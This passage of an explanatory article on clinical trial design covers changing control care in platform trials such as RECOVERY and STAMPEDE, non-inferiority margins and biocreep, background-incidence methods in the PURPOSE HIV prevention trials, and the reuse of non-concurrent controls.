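| Care fixed by the protocol | One clearly defined comparison, unless participants drop out or get the new treatment elsewhere | Stays at about 290 per arm | Falls once practice changes |
| Unrestricted usual care | Fair, but the comparator varies between hospitals and over time | Usually rises as care improves | High where care is similar |
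| Current standard in both arms, with the intervention added to one | Fair within each period | Rises to about 24,600 per arm after the change | High for adding the intervention, low for using it as a replacement |
| Old and new care side by side for an overlap period | Randomises people between old and new care | About 660 in each of four groups | High, if the new care lasts |

A fixed control is hard to maintain when participants know which treatment they are getting. They can leave, or ask their own doctor for the new treatment, as people in the FIELD trial did with other cholesterol drugs. Investigators could try to prevent this, but ICH warns that preventing events that normally occur in practice can make a trial's results less applicable to ordinary patients.

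Under unrestricted usual care, doctors may use the new standard differently in the two arms. A doctor who knows that a patient is getting the intervention may consider the new treatment unnecessary, but give it to most of the controls. The trial then compares the intervention with a partial substitute. This is a valid way to estimate the effect of a policy of offering the intervention, but it doesn't measure the benefit of adding the intervention to the new standard. ICH suggests reporting how many people in each arm used additional medication, which lets readers see any imbalance. An add-on protocol avoids most of the problem by applying the new standard equally to both arms.

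The simplest overlap randomises people between the old and new control care. This measures the effect of the new care, but not whether the intervention still helps people who receive that care. Investigators need four groups to test that: old care and new care, each with and without the intervention. In the invented trial, about 2,650 people across the four groups would give 80% power to detect that the benefit had fallen from 10 points to 1.

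### Dexamethasone in RECOVERY

RECOVERY was a platform trial, a continuing trial that adds and drops treatments while comparing them with a shared control arm. It tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, first in the United Kingdom and later in other countries. In each comparison below, patients received usual care either alone or with an additional treatment.

Dexamethasone is a corticosteroid, an anti-inflammatory drug. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) note in *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* that many guidelines advised against corticosteroids early in the pandemic. Only 8% of their usual-care group received one. The steering committee closed recruitment to the dexamethasone group on 8 June 2020 because it had enough patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* dates the announcement of the result to 16 June.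 The change in practice that followed therefore came too late to affect who joined the dexamethasone comparison or what care they started on.

RECOVERY announced its dexamethasone result while its tocilizumab comparison was still enrolling patients. *Tocilizumab in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports on patients who joined between April 2020 and January 2021, and 97% of those who enrolled after the announcement were taking corticosteroids. By 2021, the original intervention had become the control, and RECOVERY was testing higher doses of corticosteroids against usual care that normally included 6 mg of dexamethasone a day (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2025, *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)*).

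| Treatment added to usual care | Corticosteroids in the control group | Deaths by day 28, treatment v control | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, March–June 2020 | 8% received one | 22.9% v 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |
| Tocilizumab, April 2020–January 2021 | 82% at randomisation | 31% v 35% | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.94) |
| Higher-dose corticosteroids, May 2021–March 2024 | 68% low dose, 18% intermediate, 6% higher | 35% v 37% | 0.87 (0.64 to 1.18) |

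Control-group mortality was higher in the later comparisons, even though care had improved, because these comparisons involved sicker patients. The tocilizumab comparison included only patients with low oxygen and signs of inflammation, and the higher-dose results are for patients who needed ventilatory support. Using control-group mortality to track the quality of care would therefore wrongly suggest that care had got worse.

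The change in care did not bias the tocilizumab comparison, because it reached both arms equally, with 82% of each taking corticosteroids at randomisation. It could still have changed the size of the benefit. In a planned comparison, the proportional reduction in deaths was larger among corticosteroid users than among non-users (p = 0.01 for the difference). Abani and colleagues warn that this difference may be due to chance because they tested several subgroups. In the invented trial, by contrast, the new standard removed most of the benefit.

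The comparison between corticosteroid users and non-users is also weak because RECOVERY did not record corticosteroid use until 18 June 2020. The analysts assumed that earlier patients were not taking any unless the trial had assigned them dexamethasone. Some probably were, since 8% of the control group in the dexamethasone trial took it. Most non-users had also enrolled before the dexamethasone result was announced, so the comparison is largely between two periods.

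The higher-dose results show how far actual care can differ from the intended control. Nearly a fifth of the usual-care patients with follow-up data received an intermediate dose, which made the two groups more alike. The comparison also ended short of its planned size because funding ran out. The interval for its effect on the death rate runs from a 36% reduction to an 18% increase.

### Radiotherapy in STAMPEDE

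STAMPEDE is a platform trial for men starting long-term hormone therapy for advanced prostate cancer. *Flexible trial design in practice* describes how the investigators add each research treatment to standard hormone therapy. Unlike RECOVERY, STAMPEDE specified parts of the control care in its protocol, so the investigators had to change those requirements themselves.

According to *Addition of docetaxel, zoledronic acid, or both to first-line long-term hormone therapy*, the STAMPEDE trial encouraged radiotherapy for men whose prostate cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes or beyond until November 2011, then required it. Radiotherapy was optional for men whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes but no further. *Incorporating Biomarker Stratification into STAMPEDE* adds that the trial later tested radiotherapy to the prostate as a research treatment for men with newly diagnosed metastatic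 disease.

The effect of the radiotherapy rule change on each comparison depended on when patients joined and whether their cancer had spread. The docetaxel comparison enrolled men before and after the change, so its estimate for men whose cancer had not spread combines results under both rules. This may not matter much if most of these men were already having radiotherapy when it was only encouraged. Men with metastatic disease joined between October 2005 and March 2013, and *Addition of docetaxel to hormonal therapy in low- and high-burden metastatic hormone* reports that their control care was long-term hormone therapy throughout. *Cost-utility analysis of adding abiraterone acetate plus prednisone/prednisolone to long-term hormone therapy* dates the start of the abiraterone comparison to November 2011, the month of the change, so essentially all its participants joined under the new rule.

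Updating the control care does not show which of several new treatments a doctor should choose. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* points out that STAMPEDE compares each new treatment with the current standard, not with the other new treatments. A comparison with hormone therapy alone also cannot show how much abiraterone adds for a man who is also having docetaxel. In PEACE-1, a separate trial, care in both arms could include docetaxel. Median survival was 5.72 years with abiraterone and 4.72 without, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. In LATITUDE, which compared abiraterone with hormone therapy alone, the figures were 53.3 and 36.5 months. The gain was smaller in PEACE-1, at 12 months compared with about 17, but the trials enrolled different men, so docetaxel may not be the reason.

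### Ethics and the overlap period

People who join a trial should not get worse care than they would have had outside it. Wang, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments*, call it reasonable to offer participants newly approved drugs instead of keeping them on the original options. In the RECOVERY trial, 41.4% of patients on mechanical ventilators died under usual care, compared with 29.3% of those assigned dexamethasone. Withholding the drug from later control groups could have led to about 12 more deaths per 100 ventilated patients, which no gain in comparability would justify.

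The argument applies only to patients whom the new treatment has been shown to help. Among RECOVERY patients who were not receiving oxygen, 17.8% died with dexamethasone and 14.0% without it (rate ratio 1.19, 0.92 to 1.55). Investigators had no obligation to give these patients the drug and could ethically have left their control care unchanged.

A stable control gives the result a clear meaning and makes data from different periods easier to combine. These scientific reasons for keeping the control fixed are most persuasive when the evidence for the new care is weak. For example, if investigators had adopted the early sepsis protocol as their control after the Detroit trial, they could not have tested whether it improved on ordinary treatment.

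An overlap period reconciles the two arguments only when there is real doubt about the new care, because the overlap is a randomised trial of new care against old. It is easiest to justify when new care has spread without good evidence, when the evidence comes from different patients, or when there is not enough of a treatment for everyone. It is much harder to justify once the benefit is clear. In the invented trial, the roughly 1,320 people on the old care during a four-group overlap would suffer about 73 more cases of harm than they would have on the new care.

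Investigators can avoid this by testing a likely new standard treatment inside the trial before it is adopted, as RECOVERY did with dexamethasone. Horby and colleagues report that 95 patients from the dexamethasone group and 276 from its control group later entered the tocilizumab comparison, so these patients were randomly assigned to one drug, both or neither. But 371 patients are far too few to show whether one drug changes the effect of the other, unless the change is very large.

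Without an overlap, investigators can still change the care in both arms on a recorded date and report each period separately. Randomisation supports the estimate of benefit within each period but not the comparison between periods, so investigators cannot be sure that the new care caused any difference in benefit.

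## Can a new intervention be judged by older trials of the standard one?

When investigators can't ethically withhold an effective treatment, they usually test new ones against it. People might accept slightly less protection from a new treatment in return for fewer side effects, a lower price, or two injections a year instead of a daily pill. A non-inferiority trial therefore tests whether the new treatment is at most a stated margin worse than the standard one. Because such a trial usually has no untreated group, similar results in the two arms could mean that both treatments work or that neither does. To tell which, investigators rely on older trials that compared the standard treatment with a placebo, but conditions may have changed since then.

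### From the older estimate to the margin

*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains the steps using notation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Investigators first pool the older trials to estimate how much harm the standard treatment prevents compared with a placebo. They take the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect and call it M1. A new treatment that is worse than the standard by M1 may do nothing, so they choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of benefit they would accept.

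M2 is often set at half of M1, but the right fraction depends on how serious the outcome is. Schumi and Wittes imagine a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. An oral replacement that kept half of that effect would prevent 48%, which is far better than no vaccine, but few parents would want it.

At the end of the trial, the investigators calculate a 95% interval for the risk with the new treatment minus the risk with the standard. If the whole interval lies below M2, the new treatment is called non-inferior. The label can be misleading because a non-inferior treatment can still be worse than the standard, as it is when M2 is 5 percentage points and the interval runs from 1 to 4 points.

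Statisticians call this the 95–95 method because it uses two 95% intervals. The main alternative, the synthesis method, combines the older estimate and the new result into one interval. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) compares the two methods using a pair of lung cancer drugs. In an older trial, the death rate without docetaxel was 1.78 times the rate with it, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.86. M1 is therefore a death rate 1.14 times that of docetaxel, and preserving half the effect on a logarithmic scale lowers the limit to about 1.07. In a trial of pemetrexed with 400 deaths, showing that it was not much worse than docetaxel would require an observed death rate about 12% lower than docetaxel's under the 95–95 method and about 1% lower under the synthesis method. The observed rate would have to be lower because the older evidence was imprecise.

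Poor conduct can also help a new treatment pass a non-inferiority trial by making the two arms more alike, as when participants switch treatments. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of falsely claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The margins discussed here limit the loss of benefit, and FDA guidance makes no recommendations on using non-inferiority trials to evaluate a drug's safety.

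### The constancy assumption

On a scale where effects add up, such as the risk difference or the logarithm of a rate ratio, the effect of the new treatment has two parts:

effect of new v placebo, now = effect of new v standard, now + effect of standard v placebo, now

The trial estimates the first term on the right. Without a placebo group it can't estimate the second, so investigators borrow a value from the older trials. This requires the constancy assumption:

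effect of standard v placebo, now = effect of standard v placebo, then

*A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes, 2025) uses a number λ to measure how much the standard intervention's effect has changed since the older trials. The effect now is (1 + λ) times the effect then, so a λ of 0 means the effect has stayed constant, and a λ of −0.5 means the standard has lost half its effect. Randomisation in the new trial doesn't protect against such a change, because it makes only the comparison between the new intervention and the standard fair.

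Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues (2011), in *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials*, list several reasons why the standard's effect might change. Supportive care may improve, the disease may change, doctors may start using a different dose, or the patients may be different. Among people over 50 with one kind of bacterial pneumonia, older antibiotics cut 21-day mortality from 50% to 16%. A non-inferiority margin based on that 34-point benefit would be far too wide in a trial of young patients, few of whom would die without treatment. Fleming and colleagues note that companies had often recruited lower-risk patients for trials of pneumonia antibiotics.

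The older estimate of the standard treatment's effect can also be too high even if nothing has changed. Treatments become standard partly because their trials went well, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. Liu, Li and Odem-Davis, in *On robustness of noninferiority clinical trial designs against bias, variability, and nonconstancy*, describe constancy, the assumption that the standard treatment's effect has stayed the same, as "generally impossible to justify" in practice. Investigators can make it more plausible by recruiting similar patients and using similar doses and outcomes, but they can't confirm it without an untreated group.

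### How a useless treatment can pass

Suppose that large older trials found that the standard treatment cut the risk of harm from 30% to 20%. If we treat this 10-point effect as exact, a 5-point margin preserves half of it. Supportive care has since lowered the risk to 12% without treatment and 10% with the standard treatment. Suppose also that the new treatment has no effect.

| | Older trials | Now |
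|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 30% | 12% |
| Risk on the standard | 20% | 10% |
| Benefit of the standard | 10 points | 2 points |
| Highest risk allowed by a 5-point margin | 25% | 15% |
| Highest risk allowed by a ratio of 1.25 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Risk on a useless new treatment | 30% | 12% |

The margin is now larger than the standard's entire effect. Investigators who planned for a risk of 20% in both arms would recruit about 1,004 people per arm to have 80% power. The useless treatment would pass a trial of that size about 57% of the time, and it would pass 80% of the time with 1,704 people per arm. Adding participants therefore makes the wrong conclusion more likely here, although it normally protects against mistakes.

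At the old risk of 20%, a 5-point margin is the same as a limit of 1.25 times the standard's risk. If the investigators had written the margin as a ratio, the limit today would be 12.5%. A useless treatment with a 12% risk would fall just inside that limit, and in a trial with 1,004 people per arm it would pass about 5% of the time. However, a treatment exactly as good as the standard would pass only 38% of the time, and the trial would need about 2,800 people per arm to restore 80% power.

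The ratio works better here because the standard's relative effect, which fell from a 33% reduction to 17%, has fallen less than its absolute effect. If the relative reduction had stayed at a third, the risk on the standard would now be 8%. The ratio would allow a risk of at most 10%, and the useless treatment would clearly fail. The 5-point margin would allow up to 13%, so the useless treatment could still pass. Investigators should therefore set the margin on the scale where they expect the standard's effect to be more stable.

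### Biocreep

Even if conditions don't change, small losses in effectiveness can add up. Suppose the risk is 30% without treatment and 20% with treatment A. Treatment B, at 23%, passes a large trial that allows it to be up to 5 points worse than A. C, at 26%, then passes the same kind of trial against B, and D, at 29%, passes against C. D prevents one case per 100 people, compared with ten for A. Researchers call this decline biocreep, and it could also occur if developers judged each AI release only against the one before.

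Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated this problem. Each series began with a trial in which the event rate on placebo was 1.5 times the rate on the first treatment. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each of which had 500 people per arm and required the new treatment to preserve half the comparator's effect. The approved treatment with the best estimated effect became the next comparator. They drew the new treatments from nine populations, with varying spread and an average ratio of placebo event rate to treatment event rate of 1.5, 1.36 or 1.17, and ran 1,000 series for each population. They called a treatment ineffective if its ratio was 1.10 or less and harmful if it was below 1.

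They broke the constancy assumption by having the treatments work only in "susceptible" patients, whose share either varied at random between trials or fell steadily from 95% to 45%. The table gives the worst result across the nine populations when each trial stopped after 100 events.

| Conditions | Series that approved an ineffective treatment | Series that approved a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
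| Constancy held | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Susceptible share varied at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Susceptible share fell steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Share fell and analysts ignored uncertainty in the comparator's effect | 48% | 36% |

When constancy held, ineffective treatments were approved in about 1% of series or fewer in seven of the nine populations. In the other two, new treatments were mostly weak. Larger trials, with 500 events, reduced the highest rate from 6.0% to 1.0% when constancy held, but the highest rate was still 10.2% when the susceptible share fell steadily.

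The finding that biocreep is rare under constancy depends on how effective new treatments are assumed to be. In another simulation with a falling susceptible share, new treatments were on average slightly weaker than the current standard, as they might be if companies modified existing drugs to reduce side effects. In one such setting, an ineffective treatment was approved in 23% of series even with a correct analysis, compared with none when the population of new treatments stayed fixed.

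An inflated result in the first trial can also mislead investigators many trials later. In one setting that the researchers examined closely, the true ratio was at most 1.5, but the first estimate averaged about 1.93 in series that later approved an ineffective treatment and 1.74 in the others. The Detroit sepsis trial may have produced an inflated early result too.

*A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo-controlled trials. In the example above, the original placebo evidence could be used to set a permanent limit of 25%, halfway between A and no treatment, which would exclude C and D. This would stop small losses from adding up, but the limit would still become too generous if the untreated risk fell.

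### Discounted and adaptive margins

Investigators who expect the standard to have lost some of its effect can discount the older estimate before setting the margin. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues put the main ways of doing this into one test:

T = [d + (1 − f)(1 + λ)h − Δ] / √[V_d + u²(1 − f)²(1 + λ)²V_h]

Here d is the new trial's estimate of the new treatment's effect compared with the standard, and h is the older estimate of the standard's effect compared with placebo. Negative numbers mean benefit. V_d and V_h are the variances of d and h. The investigators choose f, the share of the standard's effect to preserve, and λ, the change they assume has occurred since the older trials. u sets how much of the older estimate's uncertainty enters the calculation, and is 0 for a fixed margin, 1 for the synthesis method and higher for more cautious versions. Δ is a minimum effect compared with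 placebo, and is zero if the aim is to preserve a share of the standard's effect. The new treatment passes if T is below −1.96.

In the worked example, d is +2 points, h is −10 and f is one half. If the investigators assume constancy, the top line is 2 − 5 = −3, so the useless treatment passes in a large enough trial. If they use the true λ of −0.8, the top line is 2 − 1 = +1 and the treatment fails. But the corrected margin is only 1 point, so a trial of a treatment as good as the standard would need about 14,100 people per arm to have 80% power to meet it. The investigators would also have had no good way to know that λ was −0.8.

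The 95–95 method also discounts the older effect, by an amount that depends on how precise the estimate was. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues point out that very large older trials produce a narrow confidence interval and so almost no discount, even though their size is no reason to think that care has stayed the same.

An adaptive margin changes by a rule fixed in advance, using data from the new trial. The rule might use the risk in the control arm or, for a pill, how many people are taking it. Any such rule needs its own assumption. In the worked example, if the investigators observed a risk of 10% on the standard and assumed that it still cut risk by a third, they would infer an untreated risk of 15% and set a margin of 2.5 points. The true untreated risk is 12%, so the useless treatment would still fall inside the margin. Data from the control arm can show that risk has fallen, but not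 how much the standard treatment still contributes.

### Replacing the placebo group in HIV prevention

HIV prevention trials faced all of these problems. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that HIV-negative people take to avoid infection. In the 2010 iPrEx trial, a daily pill combining emtricitabine and tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (F/TDF) cut infections by 44% among gay and bisexual men (confidence interval 15% to 63%). *Generalized Treatment as Prevention Plus Focused Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* reports that none of the participants who became infected had adequate drug levels at diagnosis. The FDA approved F/TDF for prevention in 2012.

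Once international guidelines recommended F/TDF, investigators could no longer justify giving people only a placebo. They also couldn't rely on the older trials to set a noninferiority margin, because results in women had been inconsistent and the pill's benefit depended on how regularly people took it. A margin based on people who took F/TDF every day would be much too wide for a group in which few did.

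The team behind PURPOSE 1, a trial of the twice-yearly injection lenacapavir, therefore estimated the background incidence, the rate of new infections to expect without PrEP. They tested everyone who came for screening, provided that the person was not using PrEP and had not had an HIV test in the past three months. For those who tested positive, a further blood test indicated whether the infection was recent. In simplified form, the calculation is

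incidence = recent infections / (uninfected people × average time an infection counts as recent)

If screening found 60 recent infections and 8,000 uninfected people, and infections counted as recent for half a year, the incidence would be 60 / 4,000, or 1.5 per 100 person-years. (A hundred person-years is, for example, 100 people followed for one year.)

This method does not require constancy with the old placebo trials, but it makes other assumptions. The test must correctly separate recent from older infections. The people who join must have the same underlying risk as those screened, and that risk must not change between screening and follow-up. The trial must not prevent infections through the condoms, counselling and treatment of other infections it provides. If it does, the background rate will be too high and the drug will look better than it is.

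Researchers can also use other studies to estimate the infection rate that a placebo group would have had. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues did this for cabotegravir, another long-acting injection, among women in sub-Saharan Africa. They used three studies in five African countries and adjusted for age and for gonorrhoea or chlamydia at the start. They estimated that cabotegravir prevents 92.8% of HIV infections, with an interval from 76.1% to 97.8%. This method assumes that the studies do not differ in risk after the adjustment. Contemporary data make this more plausible, but HIV rates can differ greatly between two districts in the same year.

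### What the PURPOSE trials found

PURPOSE 1 randomised girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda to lenacapavir, F/TDF or the newer daily pill F/TAF. Gilead, which makes lenacapavir, funded and designed the trial and analysed the data. PURPOSE 2 compared lenacapavir with F/TDF among men and gender-diverse people who have sex with men, at 61 sites in seven countries. The PURPOSE 2 figures below come from *Not Today*, an article on barriers to PrEP use. Rates are per 100 person-years.

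| | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background incidence | 2.41 | 2.37 |
| F/TDF | 1.69 (16 infections in 1,068 people) | 0.93 (9 in 1,088) |
| F/TAF | 2.02 (39 in 2,136) | – |
| Lenacapavir | 0 (0 in 2,134) | 0.10 (2 in 2,183) |
| Rate ratio, lenacapavir v background | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.18) |
| Rate ratio, lenacapavir v F/TDF | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.51) |

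The conclusion that lenacapavir prevented HIV infections in PURPOSE 1 hardly depends on the assumptions behind the background incidence estimate. Even if the true background rate during follow-up had been half the estimate, about 23 infections would have been expected in the lenacapavir group, and there were none. The randomised comparison with F/TDF, which does not depend on the background estimate, also favoured lenacapavir. *Zero HIV Acquisitions With Twice‐Yearly Subcutaneous Lenacapavir for PrEP* (Kiwanuka, Malahleha and colleagues, 2026) later reported no infections during 52 weeks of open-label follow-up, in which participants knew they were receiving lenacapavir.

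The background estimate matters much more for F/TAF. A 2020 trial had found F/TAF non-inferior to F/TDF, and PURPOSE 1 found no clear difference between the two pills (rate ratio 1.20, 0.67 to 2.14). But the infection rate with F/TAF was also not significantly lower than the background rate (ratio 0.84, 0.55 to 1.28). Adherence to both pills was low, so they may have looked similar because few people were taking either. Without the background estimate, the similar rates might have suggested that F/TAF worked about as well as an effective drug.

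F/TDF is an example of why an older estimate is hard to transfer to a new trial. The infection rate among participants assigned F/TDF was 30% below the background rate in PURPOSE 1 and 61% below it in PURPOSE 2. The comparison is rough because the confidence intervals are wide and the populations differ, but a margin that suited one trial might not suit the other.

### The averted infections ratio

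A ratio of infection rates can be misleading when both drugs work well. Suppose the background rate is 2.37, lenacapavir's is 0.10 and a new drug's is 0.40. People on the new drug catch HIV four times as often, yet it prevents most of the infections that lenacapavir would prevent. The averted infections ratio measures this directly:

averted infections ratio = (background rate − rate on new drug) / (background rate − rate on control drug)

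Here the ratio is 1.97/2.27, or 0.87, so the new drug prevents 87% as many infections as lenacapavir. A ratio of 1 means the two drugs prevent equally many. A non-inferiority trial could require the lower limit of the interval to exceed a chosen value, such as 0.5.

The PURPOSE rates give a ratio for lenacapavir against F/TDF of about 3.3 in PURPOSE 1 and 1.6 in PURPOSE 2. The PURPOSE 1 ratio is very unstable because F/TDF prevented so few infections in that trial. It would be 14 if the background rate were at the lower end of its interval (1.82) and 2.1 if it were at the upper end (3.19). The ratio is most useful when the control drug clearly works, and it depends on every assumption behind the background rate.

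### Testing the next drug against a highly effective one

An effective standard drug makes the next drug harder to test. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues plan a trial of a new drug against cabotegravir, assuming 3% incidence without PrEP, two years of follow-up and a new drug that prevents 95% of infections. They compare two criteria. One requires the new drug to preserve half of cabotegravir's effect on a logarithmic scale, which means preventing at least 73.2% of infections. The other requires it to prevent at least 30%, the minimum used in earlier placebo-controlled trials.

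The table gives the total number of participants needed for 90% power, allowing for uncertainty in the cabotegravir estimate. The last column, which applies to the stricter criterion, gives the lowest true efficacy of cabotegravir at which the risk of a false positive is at most 2.5%.

| Use of the older estimate | Preserve half the effect | Prevent at least 30% | Lowest cabotegravir efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
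| Take 92.8% as exact | 5,046 | 2,502 | 94.9% |
| Synthesis, assuming constancy | 7,208 | 4,324 | 92.8% |
| Synthesis, effect discounted by 23% | 10,090 | 7,208 | 86.8% |
| The same, with the older variance undiscounted | 12,012 | 14,514 | 84.3% |
| 95–95 method | 15,516 | 14,414 | 85.9% |

Under the stricter criterion, the discounted synthesis method needs about a third fewer people than the 95–95 method and tolerates nearly as much loss of effect. But the researchers chose its 23% discount by going one standard error below the estimate, and no data show that this is large enough. A trial planned conventionally, with the older estimate treated as fixed, would enroll 11,012 people under the 95–95 method. It would have 83% power instead of the intended 90%, and only 60% if cabotegravir prevented 94.7% of infections, because half of a larger effect is harder to preserve.

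The choice of criterion matters more to patients than the choice of method. At 3% incidence, about 2 of every 1,000 people on cabotegravir would catch HIV in a year, compared with about 8 on a drug that only just preserved half the effect and 21 on one that only just met the 30% criterion. Fleming and colleagues argue that when a treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, losing a substantial part of its benefit is a harm, even if the new treatment is better than nothing. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues reply that a strict criterion could rule out drugs that are cheaper or easier to take. The 30% criterion is reasonable for people who can't get cabotegravir or won't use it, but it would be a poor basis for replacing cabotegravir among people who already take it.

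## When can control data from an earlier period be reused?

A non-inferiority margin depends on older trials that other teams ran with other patients. Earlier data from within a platform trial are easier to trust. The control arm of a platform trial keeps enrolling while interventions enter and leave, so when an intervention joins in the third year, the trial already has two years of control patients. These patients are non-concurrent controls for that intervention because they could not have been randomised to it, while controls who enrol after it joins are concurrent.

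Non-concurrent controls followed the same protocol as everyone else in the trial and were randomly assigned to the control arm. Bofill Roig and colleagues consider them the ideal case of historical data. Reusing them can make a trial smaller or its estimates more precise. This is attractive in trials for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a liver disease, where each participant may need a biopsy at the start and another at the end. But randomisation made the earlier controls comparable only with people assigned to the interventions open at the time.

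### The bias from simple pooling

Suppose a trial has 200 earlier controls with a 30% risk of harm. Care then improves, and 100 current controls have a risk of 20%. The new intervention, B, enrols 100 people over the same period as the current controls. It has no effect, so their risk is also 20%. A comparison with the current controls correctly gives a difference of zero. If analysts pool all 300 controls, the control risk is

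(200 × 30% + 100 × 20%) / 300 = 26.7%

and B appears to reduce risk by 6.7 percentage points.

Analysts who pooled the controls would find a statistically significant benefit in about 29% of such trials, instead of the intended 2.5%. If every group were ten times as large, that share would rise to about 99%, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Pooling can also hide a real benefit. If control risk had risen from 20% to 30%, the pooled control risk would be 23.3%, and an intervention that cut the current risk from 30% to 23.3% would appear to have no effect.

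Adding a new intervention to a trial can itself cause a trend. In depression trials, many people improve on placebo, partly because they expect to. Bofill Roig and colleagues warn that these expectations may rise when a promising drug joins the trial, which is also the point that separates earlier controls from current ones.

One safeguard is to test whether the earlier and current controls differ, and pool them only if the test finds no significant difference. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2022) calls this "test-then-pool". The method offers little protection in a small trial. In the example, a test at the 5% level would miss the 10-point fall in control risk about half the time.

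### Adjusting for the period

Analysts can instead estimate the trend and remove it. They divide the trial into periods, starting a new one whenever an intervention enters or leaves, and fit a regression model:

expected outcome = control level in period 1 + effect of the person's intervention + effect of the person's period

The intervention effect is zero for controls, and the period effect is zero in period 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually model the logarithm of the odds instead of the expected outcome, but the example is easier to follow in percentage points.

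The model needs a second intervention to connect the periods. Suppose intervention A has been in the trial from the start and continues after B joins. There are now two ways to estimate the control risk in period 2. The direct estimate is the average among current controls. The indirect estimate is the average among earlier controls plus the change seen in A:

indirect estimate = earlier control mean + (current A mean − earlier A mean)

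The regression combines them:

control estimate = (1 − ρ) × current control mean + ρ × indirect estimate

ρ = (1/n_C2) / (1/n_C1 + 1/n_C2 + 1/n_A1 + 1/n_A2)

Here n_C1 and n_C2 are the numbers of controls in periods 1 and 2, and n_A1 and n_A2 are the numbers of people on A. The indirect estimate gets more weight when the groups used to calculate it are large and the current control group is small.

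Suppose A has 200 people at 25% risk in period 1 and 100 people at 15% risk in period 2. A's risk has fallen by 10 points, so the indirect estimate of the control group's risk in period 2 is 30% − 10 points, or 20%. This matches the direct estimate, and B correctly shows no benefit.

The value of ρ is also the proportion by which the variance of the control estimate falls. In the example it is one third, so the 200 earlier controls add as much precision as about 50 extra current ones. They add less than 200 current controls would because the model has to estimate the trend from A, and that estimate is uncertain. If A and the control group are the same size within each period, ρ cannot exceed one half, so even an unlimited number of earlier controls would at most double the effective number of current ones.

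### The equal-trend assumption

The adjustment assumes that time affects every arm equally and that its effect adds to the interventions' effects on the scale of the model. The same formula can be rearranged to show the cost of getting this wrong:

B's estimated effect = (current B mean − current control mean) + ρ × (A's effect in period 1 − A's effect in period 2)

If A's true effect stays the same, the last term averages zero. If that effect changes, a share ρ of the change ends up in the estimate for B. In every row below, control risk falls from 30% to 20%, B has the same 20% risk as the current controls, and the group sizes are the same as in the example.

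| What happened between the periods | Risk on A | Indirect estimate | Combined estimate | Apparent effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk fell by 10 points in both arms | 25% → 15% | 20% | 20% | None |
| New care reached only the controls | 25% → 25% | 30% | 23.3% | 3.3-point benefit |
| New care reached both arms but replaced most of A's benefit | 20% → 19% | 29% | 23% | 3-point benefit |
| New care made A work better | 25% → 10% | 15% | 18.3% | 1.7-point harm |
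| Risk fell by a third in both arms | 15% → 10% | 25% | 21.7% | 1.7-point benefit |

A change in care confined to the control arm breaks the assumption of equal trends. This could happen if investigators update the control arm's treatment but not A's, or if doctors give a new drug mainly to people who are not on A. A's results then don't show the improvement, so the model treats the earlier controls as if they represented current care.

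Giving everyone the new care does not solve the problem if that care changes how well A works. In the third row, which uses the risks from the earlier invented trial, most of A's benefit disappears. In RECOVERY, by contrast, tocilizumab appeared to work better in patients who were also taking corticosteroids. Bofill Roig and colleagues give the example of vaccines that protect better against some variants of a virus than others. Each vaccine's advantage over the control then changes as the most common variant changes.

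The last row shows the problem of scale described earlier. Risk fell by a third in both arms, but this model assumes it fell by the same number of percentage points in each.

Analysts could relax the assumption of equal trends by letting A have its own trend. Bofill Roig and colleagues show that the estimate for B then reduces to the difference between B and its concurrent controls. The earlier controls no longer contribute, so the extra precision they provide depends entirely on assuming that A and the control group share a trend.

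### What simulations found

Lee and Wason simulated a trial with 550 people on control and 550 on treatment A. Treatment B entered after a quarter, half or three-quarters of the controls had enrolled. The trial was meant to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and they ran each scenario 100,000 times. The table gives the largest bias in B's estimated effect, in standard deviations, when outcomes improved by 0.08 standard deviations during the trial.

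| Analysis | Gradual, straight-line trend | Sudden jump when B entered |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all controls | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Adjust for a straight-line trend | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| Adjust for period | 0 | 0 |

The largest bias from pooling earlier controls with current ones is 40% of the effect the trial was designed to detect. Lee and Wason found that pooling distorted the false positive rate unless the trend was smaller than about 0.005 standard deviations, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Adjusting for a linear trend worked only when the trend was linear, and nobody can know its shape when planning the trial.

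Lee and Wason describe period adjustment as equivalent to using concurrent controls only. This description is confusing because the concurrent-control method they compare it with analyses A and B jointly, so it already uses the earlier controls through A. That method's power was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of a simple test of B against its concurrent controls, and the formula for ρ explains why.

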